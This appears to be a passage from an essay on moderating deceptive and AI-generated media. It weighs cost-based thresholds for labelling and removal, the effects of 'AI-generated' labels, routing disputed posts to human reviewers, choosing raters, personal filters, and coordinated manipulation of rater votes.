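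p > c_fp/(c_fp + c_fn)

Suppose the harm of a miss is 3, of a wrong label 1 and of a wrong removal 9. The platform should label a post when p exceeds 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 and remove it when p exceeds 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. If the share of raters who say "deceptive" stands in for p, an evenly split post gets a label and stays up, and so does the gnome video, which 60% of raters called deceptive. A majority vote is the right rule only when both mistakes are equally harmful, so a platform that removes posts by majority vote implicitly treats a wrongly removed joke as no worse than a missed fake.

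The two thresholds are for separate yes-or-no decisions about labelling and removal. A platform that chooses between leaving a post alone, labelling it and removing it also has to consider how much harm a label prevents, because some people will believe a labelled fake anyway. The table assumes that a label prevents half the harm of a deceptive post.

| Share saying "deceptive" | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of a label | Cost of removal | Cheapest action |
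|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 1.10 | 7.20 | Nothing |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.25 | 4.50 | Label |
| 60% | 1.80 | 1.30 | 3.60 | Label |
| 90% | 2.70 | 1.45 | 0.90 | Remove |

The thresholds move to 0.40 for a label and 0.84 for removal. The evenly split post still gets a label, but if the label prevented less than a third of the harm, the platform would do better to take no action.

Publishing the thresholds would give users who appeal something to contest. The comedian could argue that the raters never saw the caption, that they didn't resemble the account's audience, or that the platform undervalues satire. Equal treatment is harder with small panels. Suppose the platform uses the simple removal threshold of 0.75, and 60% of a large population would call the gnome video deceptive. About one in six panels of ten people would have at least eight people who call it deceptive, so the platform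 would remove it. With panels of 50, only about one in 75 would cross the threshold. Two copies of the same clip could therefore be treated differently by chance unless the platform used large panels or applied one result to both copies.

### Whether a share of raters is a probability

The formula requires a probability, and a share of raters may not be one. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, applies the same formula to toxic comments and warns that a 50% share means raters are split over values, not that the platform has an even chance of making an objective mistake. The formula's results are expected costs as judged by that group of raters.

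For a question with a true answer, such as whether AI made a clip, the share of raters who say yes first has to be converted into a probability that yes is correct. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time, independently, and six out of ten say a clip is AI-made. If half of all clips are AI-made, the probability that this one is AI-made is 84%. If only 5% are, it is 22%. The same 60% share could therefore give a probability above the simple removal threshold of 0.75 or below the labelling threshold of 0.25, depending on how common AI-made clips are.

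For a question about effect, the formula can use the share of viewers deceived in place of a probability. If 60% of viewers believe the tax announcement and 40% get the joke, leaving the video alone harms the 60%, while labeling it annoys the 40%. The platform can weigh those harms directly, with c_fn and c_fp as the harm per viewer. This reading suits labels better than removal, because removal also harms the comedian, however few viewers got the joke.

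The wording of the question also affects how much weight a wrong removal gets. If raters are reluctant to call borderline clips violations because they fear harming someone, as Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, a platform that asks "does this break the rule?" and then applies a high threshold for removal counts the harm of a wrong removal twice. It would be more consistent to ask viewers whether they believed the clip and account for that harm only in the threshold.

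A platform would have to predict the shares for most posts, because it can't survey viewers about each one, and predictions can be badly off. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments for which the share of people who called each one toxic was known. When the model gave comments a 97% probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of people had called them toxic. Adjusting the model's scores halved the average error on ordinary comments. If a platform used uncorrected scores from such a model, many posts that viewers disagree about would cross the removal threshold.

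### Labels that state only how media was made

A platform can avoid judging whether media is deceptive by labeling only how it was made. A harm label warns that the content may mislead people, while a process label, such as "AI-generated", is a factual claim that doesn't accuse the maker of anything.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made image that fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to engage with the post and, after a distracting task, how much they believed its claim. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

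| Label | Belief in the claim | Stated willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated", first experiment | −0.14 (−0.24 to −0.03) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
| All labels combined, first experiment | −0.21 (−0.29 to −0.12) | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.07) |
| All labels combined, second experiment | −0.25 (−0.33 to −0.17) | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.03) |

In the first experiment, labels that called the content manipulated or reviewed by fact-checkers reduced people's willingness to share it, but the "AI-generated" label had no clear effect. In the second, a label that combined both messages reduced belief by 0.34. All these effects are modest. Every image was misleading, so the results don't show how the labels would affect satire. People also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do on a real feed.

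*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) also tested true claims and human-made images. The study asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge news posts under one of three conditions: no labels, correct "AI-Generated" labels, or labels that were sometimes wrong. When an AI image illustrated a false claim, people correctly rejected the claim 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But the labels made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Overall, people shown labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

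Many participants apparently read "AI-generated" as a sign that the claim was false. A process label can therefore mislead people about an accurate AI reconstruction, such as the mining disaster newsreel, and may make other content look more trustworthy than it is. Satirists may also lose viewers who take the label as a warning, though neither study tested that.

Makers can contest a wrong process label by showing the original footage or project files. Process labels are also harder for organised raters to distort, since votes don't change how someone made a clip. In practice, their weakness is that they treat makers unequally. In the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms labelled only 61% of uploads known to be AI-made. Anyone can avoid the label by stripping the origin data from a file, while a satirist who discloses using AI gets one.

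If a wrong or misread label has a penalty of 3 instead of 1, the labelling threshold in the simple version of the rule rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and the evenly split post no longer gets a label. So whether the mildest action is mild enough for divided cases depends partly on how viewers interpret it.

### Sending split posts to people

A platform can use disagreement to decide which posts a person should review. Yadav found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to where people disagree. Using confidence to tell a comment in the quarter with the most disagreement from one in the rest gave the right answer 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Asking the same model six questions, about threats, insults, obscenity and so on, and measuring its uncertainty across them raised the figure to 75%.

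Three extra questions, about sarcasm, coded language and whether a comment targeted a person, did not help. The method scored 52% with them, which is discouraging for satire. It also fell to 52% on a different collection of hate speech, so it may work only when the questions match the reasons people disagree.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, used a model's explanations as well as its answers. They gave one model five roles, such as protecting users from harm or defending free expression, and had each role judge 1,000 items from the same hate speech collection. They focused on cases where the five roles gave similar explanations but reached different decisions, because people who weigh the same facts differently may have conflicting values. Different explanations could mean that context was missing. This method identified the most contested items 72% of the time,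 compared with 66% for the split in the five votes alone. They note that it predicts human disagreement but does not identify its cause.

The posts a platform should review to save money differ from those it should review to find contested values. In one of Yadav's examples, a miss costs 5, a wrong removal costs 1 and human review costs 0.5. For a comment that half the raters call toxic, automatic removal has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as review, so review saves nothing. Review saves the most when about 17% of raters call a comment toxic, the point where the software switches from leaving comments up to removing them. A platform that used one confidence score for both purposes would miss many of the posts that most need a person's judgment, including satire.

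Sending a post to a person also doesn't resolve a conflict of values, because the reviewer may just add another opinion. Reviewers seem to agree more about rules than about outcomes. When Majumdar and colleagues examined cases in which one model called a post rude and another called it safe, they agreed on which model had better support in the policy 60% of the time, but on which decision was better only 40% of the time. A platform could therefore ask reviewers to record the policy clause they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes this for annotators in general, because most datasets record the label but not the guideline behind it. Recording the clause also gives users who appeal something specific to dispute.

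Routing is fair only if similar posts have the same chance of human review. If the model misses disagreement about jokes in some dialects or languages, satirists who use them will get automatic decisions while others get human review.

### Choosing whose judgments count

A platform's choice of raters affects who benefits from its moderation. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used judgments by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women were slightly more likely than men to want the same comments removed (33% compared with 30%), and Asian respondents were the most likely of any racial group (39%).

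Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams of 20 and calculated how much of the toxicity that each group perceived would be removed. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team that mirrored the US population did not protect all groups equally. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users did as well as others only when they made up more than about 40% of the team. When five raters voted on each comment, the required share rose to roughly 70%.

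These raters gave personal opinions about toxic text instead of applying a platform's rules, so the simulation doesn't describe any real platform. It also measured the benefit to readers but not the harm to people whose comments were removed. For deceptive media, differences in viewers' age or experience with AI tools are more likely to matter than differences between the groups Chen and Lee studied.

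Choosing raters from an affected group may not settle the question. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how communities use slurs about themselves, argues that views within a group vary too much for one set of members to represent it. Comedians would probably disagree with each other about satire too. The EU deepfake test gives platforms a more defensible basis for choosing raters, because it refers to the audience a deployer could foresee. A platform could show the gnome video to people like the account's likely viewers, including groups that are easier to mislead.

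If a platform published the makeup of a panel like the juries that Gordon and colleagues let moderators design, an appellant could object to it. But *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, reported nothing about who the annotators were. A platform that trains on one of those datasets can't describe the people whose views it is enforcing.

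### Personal filters

Letting each viewer decide avoids the need for one verdict. *Take the Power Back* (2026) cites a representative survey of 984 American adults that found a preference for personal moderation tools over moderation directed by the platform. Existing tools can disappoint users. Those interviewed for *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) found Reddit's "Not Safe For Work" tag too vague, and one said that TikTok's option to see less of something often brought more of it.

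In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) built a filter that learns from the posts a user hides. It starts from typical settings and learns the user's separate sensitivity levels for ten kinds of harm, such as insults and violence, relying on them fully after about 100 rated posts. It predicted users' judgments of hateful text up to 32% more accurately than systems that treated everyone alike.

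A personal filter suits offensive content better than deceptive content. People know when a post offends them, but someone who believed a fake news report has no reason to hide it, so the filter would learn nothing from the mistake. Users could instead hide all AI-generated media, but that would also hide honest satire. Nor does a personal filter protect third parties. The Scottish councillor would gain little if viewers who disliked the fake video of her could hide it while others went on believing it.

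Outsiders can't easily manipulate a filter that learns only from its owner. But someone whose post is filtered has no decision to appeal, and if thousands of filters hide the same comedian's videos, the comedian may notice only that their audience is shrinking. Personal filters therefore work best when a common rule applies first and they sort only the content it allows.

### Organised raters

Whenever votes affect an outcome, people have a reason to organise them. Suppose ten honest raters split evenly over a parody, so the simple rule would label it. If ten of the maker's supporters then vote "satire", the share who say "deceptive" falls to 5 in 20, and the platform removes the label. If eleven opponents vote "deceptive" instead, the share rises to 16 in 21, and the platform removes the parody. A fixed threshold makes this problem worse, because organisers know how many votes they need.

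Requiring agreement across political divides, as Community Notes does, makes manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated raters could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes past the threshold for publication with fewer than ten ratings each. Some of the researchers work at X, which has since added defences. In simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a bad-faith minority of 5% to 20% of raters could also block helpful notes that they targeted.

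Much of the risk comes from letting people choose what they rate. If a platform assigned raters at random, a group making up 2% of the pool would have one member, on average, on a panel of 50, which could shift the result by about two percentage points. However, volunteers sometimes choose a post because they recognise the original footage, and random assignment could lose that knowledge. A platform could let those volunteers submit evidence and leave the vote to the random panel.
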